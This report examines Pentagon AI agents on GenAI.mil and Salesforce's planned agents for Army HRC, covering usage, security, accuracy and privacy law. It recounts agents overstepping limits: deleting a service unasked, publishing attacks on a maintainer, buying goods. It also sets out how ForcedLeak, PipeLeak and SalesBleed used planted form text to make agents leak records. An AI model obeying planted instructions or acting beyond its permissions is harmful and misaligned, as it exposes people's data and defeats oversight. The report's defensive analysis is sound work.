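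A few popular agents can raise the average a lot, because each can have thousands of sessions a week. If 1% of the agents accounted for half the sessions (an illustrative guess), the rest would average about five sessions each, including some in which the builder was checking that the agent worked. Most of the 103,000 agents were therefore probably experiments or personal tools, and their number mainly shows how easy agents are to make. A rarely used agent can still be useful, since one that drafts a monthly report needs only one session a month.

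Use may also have fallen from an early peak, since people often try a new tool once and forget about it. The 1.1 million sessions in the roughly five weeks since the launch average about 220,000 a week, more than the official's current figure of 180,000.

CDAO reported "hundreds of thousands" of agents in June. Nobody appears to have published a newer count of sessions, so it is unknown whether use has kept up with the number of agents.

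The portal as a whole passed a million users in just over a month. By June it had 1.5 million, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*). Michael said they used AI "every day", which seems to have been an exaggeration. In September another official, James Mazol, said about half a million people used the portal nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

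Half a million is still about one in six of the department's three million personnel. That figure is more informative than the total number of users, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered everyone to log in. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes his December memo, which told staff to make AI part of their routine "every single day".

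The latest totals conflict. Mazol said on September 22 that 1.7 million people had ever used the portal. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a senior official's figure of more than 2 million for a single week. Mazol may have been repeating an old number, since *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) had reported nearly the same total at the start of July.

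In May, CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported that GenAI.mil had processed more than 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users, or about 44 each. Salesforce projects that HRC's agents will have almost 57 million conversations every month, but the whole department took more than five months to send that many prompts.

### ChatGPT and Grok

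On August 31 the department added ChatGPT and Elon Musk's Grok to the portal, both of which let users save a setup and reuse it. The Department of War listed "custom GPTs", versions of ChatGPT with a user's own instructions and files, among the main features. A person familiar with OpenAI's work suggested using ChatGPT for repeated jobs such as filling out travel forms (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Grok has "reusable playbooks", according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

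An official told Vincent that the department wanted to avoid depending on a single AI supplier. Simple staff-built agents suit that aim fairly well because they are easier to move than a Salesforce agent. They consist mostly of written instructions and documents, which a builder could probably copy from Gemini to ChatGPT in a few minutes, though the new version would need testing.

More agents also need more computing capacity. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that the department was looking at how to change its approach to agents, and that the shortage of computing capacity "scares me", Harper reported. An abandoned agent presumably uses little capacity unless it runs on a schedule, as Schaeffer's does, and keeps producing briefs.

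### Human review and other safeguards

A person is supposed to review whatever the agent drafts before submitting it. The instructors at Tinker also taught that users are accountable for checking the output and that commanders keep the authority to decide.

None of the public descriptions mentions software that enforces this review. In May, the agent could not send its own brief, which was one of the limits that annoyed Schaeffer. That limit partly enforced the review because a person had to pick up the brief and pass it on, but that person could still have sent it without reading it.

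Careful review also takes up some of the time the agents are supposed to save. Michael said AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. If that includes review, the reviewer has less than a day to check a report that used to take five weeks of work.

Officials also point to the portal's IL5 authorization and to the department's test and evaluation team. Michael compared the rules for AI to those for a web browser, which staff could also use to look up things they shouldn't. The comparison works for deliberate misuse but is less helpful for mistakes, because agents, unlike browsers, write reports and can introduce errors into them.

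Training has lagged behind use. When the portal opened, the department had not yet released comprehensive guides or formal training, sources told DefenseScoop. Michael said that by June, 50,000 people had signed up for training and others were on a waiting list. That is about one in 30 of the portal's users at the time, and Michael did not say how many had finished. Google also runs sessions with CDAO, and the one at Tinker was so full that latecomers stood. Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*, reported that a task force places technical experts in units such as the 82nd Airborne Division.

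### When agents go wrong

Breaking Defense listed three cases that skeptics cite, all from outside the Pentagon. In the first, an Amazon agent called Kiro reportedly tried to upgrade a software service by deleting it and starting again. It did so without asking anyone and caused a 13-hour outage. The best reply is that staff-built agents, at least as Schaeffer found them in May, could not reach the department's internal systems, so they could not delete anything there.

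In the second case, a programmer who maintained a public software resource rejected an agent's proposed change. The agent responded by publishing essays accusing the programmer of prejudice against AI. One of the Pentagon's agents could have drafted such an essay, but if it could not even send an email, it probably could not have published one.

The third agent ran a vending machine for the Wall Street Journal and bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes". Neither Google nor the department has said that the agents on GenAI.mil can spend money.

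These replies are good for now, but they depend on limits that users like Schaeffer want removed. If an agent could email the morning brief to the team, it could also send it to the wrong people. The three cases are already more relevant to Salesforce's agents, because Salesforce promotes their ability to take actions such as preparing purchase orders.

Andrew Mapes, a senior official in CDAO, replied more generally that the department was in a race and could not take five or ten years to bring in each new technology. Five years would be far too long, but a few months of testing an agent that drafts award forms would do little to help an adversary.

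### Replacing people who left

Another reason for the push is that the department has fewer people. The Deferred Resignation Program let federal employees agree to resign but stay on the payroll for several months. In April, Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, said the department had "lost some really, really good people" and that the pressure on staffing would continue. The war with Iran was adding to the work. Glassman presented GenAI.mil as a way for the remaining staff to cope, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*.

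Glassman gave the example of a report to Congress. The team responsible had shrunk, so Glassman told the team to use GenAI.mil and do the best it could. About a week later, the team said the report was the best it had written in five years. The team was judging its own work, and outsiders cannot compare the report with earlier ones because Glassman did not name it.

The story is a fair argument for giving a short-staffed office better tools, but weak evidence that AI has made up for the losses. Glassman doubted there would be "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains, and compared the change to the move from typewriters to PCs. No single number could measure either change, but offices can time particular tasks and count errors.

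Staff losses also make human review harder. Someone who has written the same report for five years will notice a figure that looks wrong, while a newcomer may accept any draft that reads well. If the experienced people took the resignation offer, the office has lost some of its best reviewers just as it begins to rely on AI drafts. The remaining staff may also worry that finishing reports on time with AI will make it harder to argue for filling the vacancies.

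### Staff-built and vendor-built agents

The table compares these agents with the ones Salesforce plans for HRC.

| | Staff-built agents on GenAI.mil | Salesforce's agents for HRC |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds them | Anyone with access to the portal | Presumably HRC's administrators and Salesforce's consultants |
| What data they reach | Public sources and uploaded files, as of May 2026 | HRC's case histories and approved Army sources |
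| Who they serve | The builder and colleagues | HRC's analysts, plus soldiers, veterans and families |
| Who answers for them | The person who uses the output | HRC for the setup and decisions, Salesforce for the product |

The two routes overlap somewhat. Agent Designer came with some ready-made agents, and Allan Day, a Salesforce vice president, told DefenseScoop that "anybody" in the military should be able to build on the company's platform.

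They also overlap for HRC's analysts. If HRC's rules allow it, an analyst could already upload a case file to Gemini or ChatGPT and ask for a summary. Salesforce's version would spare the analyst the uploading, which is a minor convenience for one case but would add up over 1,500 cases a day.

There is no overlap for veterans and families, because GenAI.mil is open only to service members, civilian employees and contractors. Veterans and families are also less able to catch a mistake than an officer checking a draft after-action report, who was usually present for the events it describes.

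When an officer who built a popular agent moves to a new post, someone else has to keep its documents up to date, and the department has not said publicly who that should be. A staff-built agent is good enough for a monthly report, but a service for millions of people needs a permanent owner. With a contract, HRC at least has a supplier to call.

Service members can also buy agents themselves. AI Cowboys, a startup run by a retired Air Force senior master sergeant, offers 450 of them for $29 a month, for tasks such as performance reports and award forms, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military-Specific AI Tools Aim to Ease Admin Workload*. These agents are not part of any department program, and the founder, Michael Pendleton, said sensitive work would require an authorized version.

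### Whether Salesforce was first

Before the August announcement, Kendall Collins told reporters that Salesforce was the first commercial software company to bring "an agentic platform that's been productive in the commercial side" into national security. DefenseScoop and MeriTalk quoted the claim without questioning it.

Google, a commercial software company, had done this almost five months earlier with Agent Designer, a version of a tool from its Gemini line. Department staff had used agents built with it more than a million times by mid-April, well before Salesforce announced its IL5 authorization.

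Google's agents were at work in the department when Collins spoke, and there is no public evidence that any of Salesforce's were. Salesforce could reply that its own agents can open cases and start purchase orders, while Google's tool makes customized chatbots. Schaeffer's review supports that description of Google's tool. Salesforce could also argue that Agentforce had a longer record with businesses. It may well be the first to connect commercial agents to the Army's personnel cases, but that would be a narrower claim, and Salesforce can make it only once HRC switches the agents on.

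## Evidence on the security and accuracy of such agents

Agentforce's longer record with businesses includes three security flaws that outside researchers disclosed between September 2025 and September 2026. Each let a stranger get an agent to leak customer records by typing text into a public web form. Salesforce fixed all three. In 2025, Salesforce's own researchers found that the best model they tested failed about four in ten single requests. Today's models are much better, so that result is a poor guide to how often HRC's agents would be wrong.

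### ForcedLeak

A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. An agent summarizing a letter may follow a sentence in the letter that looks like an instruction. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the planted text comes from something the agent reads rather than from its user.

The security firm Noma found that Agentforce was open to this kind of attack, named the flaw ForcedLeak, and told Salesforce about it on July 28, 2025. The Hacker News (2025) described how it worked, drawing on Noma's report. Many companies use a Salesforce feature called Web-to-Lead, which puts a form on a public website and turns each submission into a record of a possible customer. An attacker could put instructions in the form's description box. When an employee later made a routine request for Agentforce to process the new record, the agent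 also followed the attacker's instructions to look up other customer records and send them out as part of a request for an image.

Salesforce's software restricted which web domains it could contact. But one approved domain had expired, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5.

ForcedLeak scored 9.4 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, where scores of 9 or higher are critical. Its initial score was 9.1, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. The score measures how easy an attack would be and how much damage it could do, not whether one has occurred. Salesforce Ben reported that any organization using Agentforce with Web-to-Lead enabled might have been exposed.

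Salesforce took back the expired domain and began enforcing a list of approved web addresses, called Trusted URLs, for everything its agents produce. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that the list became mandatory and that each customer's administrators have to add the outside domains their agents need. Salesforce described the list as protection against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection", meaning it was meant to keep the data in even if the agent obeyed the attacker.

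That was a sensible place for the barrier. Salesforce acknowledged in *Mitigating LLM Risks* that, given how language models work, "there's no certain method to prevent such attacks".

### Two more flaws in 2026

In April 2026 another firm, Capsule Security, disclosed a flaw called PipeLeak. Attackers could again exploit it through a public form for sales leads, but this time the agent could send the data out by email, so a list of approved web addresses would not necessarily have helped. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) also reports a similar flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, so the problem is not limited to Salesforce. According to Claw Times, a news site that cited VentureBeat, Salesforce fixed the particular case and made its agents ask a person to confirm email actions unless a customer changes the setting.

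The third flaw, SalesBleed, bypassed the Trusted URLs list. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reported that researchers at Zenity Labs again started from a Web-to-Lead form. The list did not catch the lookups that computers make to find an internet address, and the agent leaked the data through them. No employee had to click anything. In their test, the researchers asked for company names and deal sizes, but they said the agent could have fetched anything its record search could reach.

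An agent could also post a fraudulent message in a company's internal Slack channel under its own name, and colleagues might well trust it. According to a Japanese account, *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026), Zenity reported the flaws on June 1 and confirmed on August 19 that Salesforce had closed the way around Trusted URLs (Poireault gives August 18). The last fix, which makes a person approve each Slack post, was in place by September 21 (三村, 2026). The published material contained no sign that anyone had used the attack for real.

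When Salesforce announced the IL5 authorization on August 5, the commercial version of Agentforce had a leak that the company had known about for nine weeks and not fully fixed. The IL5 version may have had the same flaw, since it comes from the same product line, but neither Poireault nor 三村 mentions it. Fixes could also reach the government version later than the commercial one if DISA has to review them first.

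### Why blocking most attacks is not enough

Vendors can train a model to ignore planted instructions, known as prompt injection, or use a filter to look for them, and both help. Härtfelder's *Salesforce* describes checks for prompt injection in Salesforce's Trust Layer, the software that sits between its agents and the language models. But Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, argues that "99% is a failing grade" for such defenses, because an attacker will look for the 1% that gets through.

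If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and someone who tries 300 times has a 95% chance. A stranger can make 300 attempts through a web form with fairly little effort, unless somebody notices.

More people seem to be trying to attack AI agents. Constantin reported in *AI agent security* (2026) that four research teams had broken AI agents through the same underlying flaw within ten days in July 2026. A month later, Underhill reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) that criminals were developing tools for this kind of attack.

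Zenity attributed the danger to three conditions: the agent reads text from outsiders, can reach sensitive data, and can display links or images that carry data out. Willison calls much the same combination the "lethal trifecta" and argues that the only reliable defense is to remove one of the three.

HRC could do little about the first two, because its work consists of reading what soldiers, veterans and families send in, and most useful answers depend on personal records. That leaves the third, the ways data can get out, which Willison also considers the easiest part to remove.

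### Which protections would help at HRC

HRC presumably has little use for forms that collect sales leads, but case descriptions typed by veterans and letters attached to their cases are the same sort of text. If one of them contained planted instructions, the agent could read them when an analyst asked for a summary. The agent would be running with the analyst's permissions, which may cover many other people's files. Those files would interest a foreign intelligence service.

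Much of what makes IL5 strict does not protect against planted text. Separate hardware and American staff keep intruders away from the servers, but planted text arrives as an ordinary case, and the agent uses access that HRC gave it on purpose. Other protections would help, some of them a lot.

| Protection | Likely effect on planted instructions |
|---|---|
| Government-only cloud run by US personnel | None, because the attacker does not need to break in |
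| Narrow permissions for the agent | Limits which records it could expose |
| No actions for sending email or posting messages | Removes those ways out |
| Trusted URLs | Blocks many outgoing links, though SalesBleed got around it |
| Exclusion of Slack from the IL5 authorization | Should remove the Slack routes if HRC keeps the agents' data at IL5 |
| Army login for people who contact HRC | Shows who sent the text but does not make it safe |
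| Identity check in fixed code | Stops a message from talking the agent into treating someone as verified |
| Human approval before an action | Stops the action if the person notices something wrong |
| Logs | Help investigators afterwards |

Data masking would help too, and PromptArmor, a security company, recommends it for Salesforce customers, but Salesforce has switched it off for agents.

*Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports similar advice from Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a security training organization. They recommend "default-deny", which means that an agent can reach only the data an administrator has specifically allowed. They consider instructions in the prompt to be only suggestions.

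Permissions matter most for the agent that talks to the public, because its replies can themselves leak data. Someone who tricked that agent into looking up another soldier's record could read it on the screen. A database rule that returns only the logged-in person's record would prevent this however the question was worded, whereas a list of approved web addresses would not.

Planted text could also do harm without any data leaving the system. A person applying for a benefit could try to make the agent omit an unfavorable document from its summary. If this worked, the analyst would decide based on a slanted summary, and outgoing traffic would look normal. This is another reason for analysts to read the original file before making important decisions.

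### What CRMArena-Pro tested

An agent can also give wrong answers when nobody is attacking it. In May 2025, Salesforce AI Research published *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), a test of agents doing customer service and sales work. The team filled two working copies of Salesforce's software with records of invented companies, one selling to other businesses (29,101 records) and one selling to consumers (54,569 records). They also asked people who use such systems at work to try them out, and about two thirds rated the data realistic or highly realistic.

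The researchers wrote 100 questions for each of 19 tasks at each company. An agent might have to send a case to the right queue, spot a combination of products that the company's rules forbid, or use help articles to answer a question. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, each of which could search the records before it had to reply.

In one version, the agent got the whole request at once. In the other, it had to talk with a customer simulated by a language model, who gave the necessary details bit by bit. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, and the ranges in the table cover its results at the two companies.

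| Kind of work | Single request | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Following a set procedure | 83–90% | 40–55% |
| Searching records and calculating | 58–65% | 36–38% |
| Checking something against company policy | 41–42% | 26–27% |
| Finding and using information in documents | 35–36% | 20–21% |
| Average | 54–58% | 30–35% |

Of the work planned for HRC, routing cases is closest to the top row, while answering policy questions is closer to the two kinds of work with the weakest results. The document scores may be a little too low, because the researchers graded some written answers by how many words they shared with a reference answer, so a correct reply in different words could lose points.

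The drop in performance during conversations matters for HRC because people rarely give all the facts in their first message. The soldier with the missing award might not say which award it is or whether there is a copy of the order. The researchers looked at 20 of Gemini's failed conversations and found that in nine it had not collected all the information it needed. Models that asked more questions tended to score better.

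The models tested are at least a year and a half old, and current ones would probably do far better. Huang and colleagues also used a general method for running agents, without the scripts that Salesforce now recommends for sensitive steps. The 40% failure rate is therefore not a reliable estimate for HRC's agents. The results still show that an average can hide a very large spread, since the same model got 90% on one kind of work and 36% on another at the same company.

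### Keeping secrets

CRMArena-Pro included another 480 questions that an agent should have refused to answer. Some were requests for another customer's phone number or order details, and others were for internal sales figures or unpublished pricing rules. With ordinary instructions, the highest refusal rate for any model was 2.9%, which occurred when the questions were part of a conversation. Four of the nine models never refused when the questions were single requests.

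The researchers then added an instruction to decline requests for sensitive information. GPT-4o-mini, one of the weaker models, had refused none of the single requests but now refused 63%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached only 24%, and its score on two ordinary customer service tasks fell from 39% to 33%. The instruction worked less well for most models during conversations, possibly because they stopped taking it into account as the exchange went on.

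The test gave the models open access to the records and let them decide what to reveal, which no competent administrator would do with personnel files. Its results therefore don't mean that a Salesforce agent will hand out phone numbers to anyone who asks. They show what can happen if permissions are too broad and the prompt is the only safeguard, a problem the security flaws also exposed.

Salesforce's researchers are still working on agent security. On December 3, 2026, Joseph, Venkit and colleagues, including three people who also wrote CRMArena-Pro, published *Guarding the Agentic Conversation*, about protecting conversations between agents. The paper opens with a test in which an AI system called Muse gave out strangers' bank balances during a chat about fishing.

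### What company counts leave out

Companies usually report how much an agent is used, which is easier to count than how often it is right. Salesforce (2025) reported that visitors had started 100,000 chats with the Agentforce agent on its website, and that 30,000 chats had contributed to sales leads. It also said the time needed to assess a potential customer had fallen by 40%. The company wrote that visitors got "accurate answers in seconds", but gave no accuracy figure with those results.

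The number of sales leads suggests that the agent was useful for its purpose, because a visitor who received nonsensical answers would be unlikely to talk to a salesperson next. HRC has no equivalent measure, since a soldier can leave satisfied with a wrong answer.

Figures for conversations "handled" or "resolved without a human" have a similar weakness, because they can include people who got a wrong answer or gave up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people write to an agent and 80 of them never reach a member of staff. Of those 80, 65 get a correct answer, 10 get a wrong one and believe it, and 5 give up. A company could accurately report that the agent handled 80% of the conversations, even though only 65% of the people got what they needed from it.

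An independent check needs graders who know the rules and do not work for the seller. Ryan Von's review, which Military Times cited, was independent, but one reviewer's early impressions are not enough to establish an error rate.

### If one answer in a hundred is wrong

Nobody has published an error rate for HRC's agents, so any figure is hypothetical. If 1% of conversations produced one wrong answer each, there would be 550,000 wrong answers a month at the volume Salesforce projects, but far fewer at a more believable volume.

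| Conversations a month | 0.1% wrong | 1% wrong | 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 million, Salesforce's projection | 55,000 | 550,000 | 2.75 million |
| 225,000, about the number of contacts HRC's service center and career managers had in 2020 and 2021 | 225 | 2,250 | 11,250 |
| 50,000, about the number of cases HRC opens now | 50 | 500 | 2,500 |

At the middle volume, a 1% error rate gives 75 wrong answers a day. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how accurate the alternatives are. HRC's staff make mistakes too, and a soldier who cannot reach them may ask a friend or rely on an old web page. If those sources are wrong 5% of the time, an agent that is wrong 1% of the time would be an improvement.

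It also depends on which answers are wrong. Most mistakes would probably be minor, such as a link to the wrong form, which wastes 20 minutes of someone's time. Suppose 99% of the 2,250 wrong answers are like that and the other 1% each cost someone $10,000 in benefits. The minor mistakes would waste about 740 hours a month, worth $37,000 at $50 an hour. The 22 or 23 serious ones would cost people about $225,000, six times as much. Halving the number of minor mistakes would cut the error rate almost in half but reduce the total loss by only about 7%.

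Some errors are easier to correct than others. A soldier who gets a broken link will notice and ask again, but one who gets the wrong deadline for sending documents to a promotion board may not find out until after the board has met. If the agent shows one soldier's medical details to another, HRC can fix the fault but cannot undo the disclosure.

An agent working from an outdated document could also give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. Ten clerks who are unsure about a rule will probably not all make the same mistake, and one of them may ask a supervisor. But HRC could correct the agent's document once and search the logs for the people affected, which would be almost impossible with ten clerks on the telephone.

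A low overall error rate can also hide a high error rate for a small group. Suppose 98% of questions are common ones, and the agent gets one in a thousand of those wrong. The other 2% concern unusual careers, such as that of a soldier who moved between the National Guard and the active Army several times, and the agent gets 45% of those wrong. Its overall error rate is still about 1%, but soldiers with unusual careers get wrong answers almost half the time, and they are also the least likely to find the right answer elsewhere.

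### From business rules to Army rules

The security evidence applies to HRC better than the accuracy evidence does. An agent that mistakes a customer's text for an instruction can make the same mistake with a veteran's letter, because the error doesn't depend on the subject of the text. Whether an attack succeeds would depend on how HRC has set up the agent's permissions and actions, and on which fixes the IL5 version has.

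Accuracy depends on the subject much more than security does. A business writes its own return policy and can simplify it if customers or agents keep getting it wrong. The Army's Human Resources Command has to apply laws and department-wide rules as well as the Army's own, and it cannot rewrite most of them to make them easier for an agent. The right answer may depend on whether a person served in the active Army, the Reserve or the Guard, and sometimes on which rules applied decades ago. A company can also replace a faulty product or refund the money when its agent makes a mistake, but a mistake that has affected a promotion is harder to correct.

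Commercial results are therefore most useful for judging how an agent would handle the simplest part of HRC's work. An agent that can reliably tell a customer how to reset a password or check on an order can probably tell a veteran how to request a copy of service records. Simple questions like these may make up a large share of those HRC gets. But commercial results are weak evidence that an agent can work out whether an award from a deployment 15 years ago counts toward a promotion today.

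HRC could check the agent's accuracy by testing it on old questions with known answers, but it would need a fairly large sample. If the agent answered all of 300 randomly chosen questions correctly, HRC could be about 95% confident only that the true error rate was below 1%. Very few of those questions would be about disability pay or mixed service in the Guard and the active Army, so HRC would need a separate sample for each subject where mistakes do the most damage.

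## The law on personnel records, automated decisions and wrong advice

If an AI agent wrongly tells a veteran that a benefit is safe, the government usually cannot pay what the law does not allow, even if the veteran reasonably believed the agent. The same is true of wrong answers from human officials. The main law protecting personnel files is the Privacy Act of 1974. Other rules require safeguards for some government uses of AI, and the main safeguards depend on how much a decision relies on the AI's output.

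### The Privacy Act and personnel files

The Privacy Act covers any group of records from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name or identifying number, which includes HRC's personnel files. The law's text, in the Department of Justice's *The Privacy Act of 1974* (1974), does not mention AI, so the same rules apply when an AI agent handles a file.

An agency generally needs a person's written consent to disclose their record. One exception is for agency staff who need the record to do their jobs. Another is for "routine uses", which the agency has announced publicly and which are compatible with its reason for collecting the information.

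The staff exception depends on whether an employee needs a record, while Salesforce's software checks whether the employee has permission to open it. An HRC analyst may have permission to open thousands of files but need only one for the case at hand. If an agent using the analyst's access put another soldier's medical details into a summary, the disclosure could be illegal even though the software had worked as configured.

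When a contractor runs a record system for an agency, the agency must apply the act's requirements to that system. The contractor's employees can face the same criminal penalties as agency staff for willfully disclosing a record. It is less clear how these rules apply to a company whose language model reads part of a file for a few seconds and keeps nothing, so the contract terms are very important.

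Records that an agency uses to make a decision about someone must be accurate, relevant, timely and complete enough for the decision to be fair. A case summary saved in a soldier's file is probably itself a record under the act. If a specialist relied on a summary that left out a letter supporting the soldier's claim, the soldier could argue that HRC had broken this rule. The act helps much less when an agent misstates Army policy, because a general statement of policy is not a record about anyone.

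People can also see their records and ask for corrections. If the soldier with the missing award requested a correction, HRC would have to acknowledge the request in writing within 10 working days, then promptly correct the record or refuse. If it refused, it would have to give the reason and explain how to ask a senior official for a review. That review should normally take no more than 30 working days, and a soldier who loses can go to court.

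An agent could send the acknowledgment within seconds. It could also mistake the correction request for a question, check the file and reply that the file lists no such award. The soldier might take that as a refusal and give up without learning that they have a right to a review. HRC could prevent this by having the agent open a correction case whenever someone disputes what a record contains.

When an agency creates or revises a record system, it must publish a notice describing the records, who uses them and how long it keeps them. The public gets at least 30 days to comment on a new use. An agent that helps the same staff use the same files for the same purpose might fit an existing notice. A log of conversations that staff can search by a soldier's name looks more like a new set of records.

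The act's rules on computer matching come closest to regulating automated decisions. They cover practices such as comparing a list of benefit recipients with another agency's earnings data. Before an agency stops someone's payments because of a match, it must generally verify the information, notify the person and allow time to contest the finding. These rules would not cover an agent that only gave a veteran wrong information about eligibility.

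### The White House safeguards for "high-impact" AI

The main government-wide rules on AI are in memo M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. In the memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, OMB director Vought (2025) told agencies to apply extra safeguards to "high-impact" AI. This is AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, someone's rights, employment or access to critical government services.

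Under the memo, some uses of AI count as high-impact unless an official documents why they do not meet the definition. These uses include judging requests for critical benefits, deciding whether someone remains eligible for them, and setting pay or promotion in "Federal employment". The memo does not specify whether that phrase covers soldiers, but AI that was a principal basis for a soldier's promotion would probably meet the general definition anyway.

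Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world results. It must also write an impact assessment, have someone outside the development team review it, and get a signature from the official who accepts the risk. These steps would partly fill the gap left by the IL5 review, which does not require testing whether an agent's answers are correct.

Once the AI is in use, the agency must monitor it, train the staff who operate it and provide suitable human oversight. Users must have a way to give feedback. Where appropriate, people affected by a decision must be able to get a timely human review and appeal. If the agency cannot meet the requirements, it must stop using the AI.

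These safeguards have two main exceptions. A small, short pilot is exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, though the agency should still apply the safeguards where practicable and let people opt out if possible. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement after a written risk assessment, but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days. HRC could run a limited trial without completing every step, but it would be hard to justify treating a permanent service for 9.2 million people as a pilot.

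#### How far the memo binds the Defense Department

The safeguards apply to the Defense Department. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report each high-impact use individually. But unlike civilian agencies, the department does not have to publish an inventory of its AI uses, so outsiders cannot look up HRC's agents in a public list.

The department must, as far as the law allows, publish summaries of its waivers and of any decision that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact. Those summaries may be the public's best chance of learning how HRC classified its agents.

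M-25-21 also does not cover AI that is part of a national security system. Routine personnel software is generally not such a system, according to NIST's *national security system*, but a personnel system can qualify on other grounds, such as holding classified information, under the text of the law in CustomsMobile's *44 USC 3552*.

The memo probably covers HRC's agents, because they would handle unclassified personnel cases. It may not cover the same Salesforce product when a commander uses it to ask about operations, even though the IL5 authorization allows both uses.

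The memo was apparently still in force in late August 2026. Kupor (2026) applied it in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, a memo to all agencies. Kupor heads the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the civilian federal workforce.

The White House has also issued rules for AI contracts. GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* reports that agencies must ask AI vendors for documents that include test scores for accuracy and bias, and that agencies had until March 2026 to update their policies. If the Army's contract includes these terms, the Army may be entitled to test results that the public has not seen.

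### The Defense Department's own policy

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy with seven priority projects, including one for office work called Enterprise Agents. The strategy describes this project in one sentence, as a "playbook" for developing and deploying agents quickly and securely (Department of War, 2026). The department repeats that sentence on its AI website. The sentence does not specify which questions an agent may answer for a soldier or who is responsible for a mistake.

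The rest of the strategy is mostly about speed. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute.

The board cannot waive the Privacy Act, because Congress passed it. It probably cannot waive M-25-21 either, since that memo comes from the White House and has its own waiver process. The board is most likely to waive the department's internal rules on testing, and an office deploying agents might well want some of them waived.

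Hegseth also wanted the newest AI models available within 30 days of their public release. Under M-25-21, an agency using high-impact AI has to reassess it after a significant change, which could include a new model. HRC could adopt new models that quickly and still reassess them if it kept a set of test questions and reran them on each one. But the strategy requires measuring deployment speed, usage and mission impact, and does not mention error rates.

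DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reported in June that a presidential directive called for closer partnerships with AI companies and better protection of advanced models. Congress's fiscal 2026 defense act also contains binding provisions on AI, according to Courtney (2026) in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*.

The Privacy Act, M-25-21 and the January strategy contain no rule specifically for agents that advise soldiers or handle their files. Unless a more specific rule applies, HRC has to work out what the general rules in these documents require for such agents.

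### When an agent gets a benefit rule wrong

Suppose a veteran receives $1,500 a month from a disability program. By law, anyone who earns more than $40,000 in a year loses the next six months of payments. The veteran earns $38,000 and asks an agent whether earning another $6,000 in overtime would affect the benefit. The agent finds an old policy with no earnings limit and answers that it would not. The veteran works the overtime and earns the extra $6,000, but loses $9,000 in benefits.

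The program and numbers are invented, but the situation closely resembles the one in the Supreme Court case *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Charles Richmond, a welder for the Navy in San Diego, retired on a disability pension because of poor eyesight and then drove a school bus part-time. In 1986 he had a chance to work overtime and asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn.

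The specialist described a rule that Congress had replaced four years earlier, and gave Richmond an official form that repeated it. Under the old rule, Richmond would have lost his pension only if he earned too much two years in a row, but the new rule required only one year. He earned $19,936 that year and lost six months of payments, or $3,993.

Richmond argued that the government should have to honor its advice under a legal principle called estoppel. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court ruled against him 7–2. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that the Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only when Congress has authorized them. If an official's mistake could create a right to payment, officials could give away money that Congress had refused to spend.

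Justice John Paul Stevens voted with the majority but thought its constitutional argument was wrong. Congress had already funded the pension program, so in his view the dispute was only about how to run it. His objection is reasonable, but later decisions have followed the majority's rule.

In *Wall v. Office of Personnel Management* (1996), the Federal Circuit held that mistaken advice from OPM could not override the law, even in a letter. OPM has applied the same rule to a claim about annual leave. A saved transcript of the agent's answer would prove what it told the veteran, but would not create a right to the money.

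The *Richmond* rule depends on what Congress has authorized, not on who gave the advice, so it should apply to AI agents and clerks alike. But one of Kennedy's practical arguments fits AI agents less well. He argued that the government could not expect perfect performance from hundreds of thousands of employees, and would offer less advice if it were liable for their mistakes.

HRC can control a single agent much more closely than thousands of people, and can correct a bad source for everyone at once. That is a good argument for Congress to compensate people whom an agent misleads, but it does not let a court order the payment without authorization from Congress.

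#### What remedies remain

The veteran could still appeal if the office had misread the benefit law. If the office had read it correctly, suing the government over the advice would be difficult. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some suits over harm caused by government employees, but it excludes claims for misrepresentation. M-25-21 does not create rights for the public either. *Richmond* concerned a claim against the government, so it does not settle whether someone could sue Salesforce.

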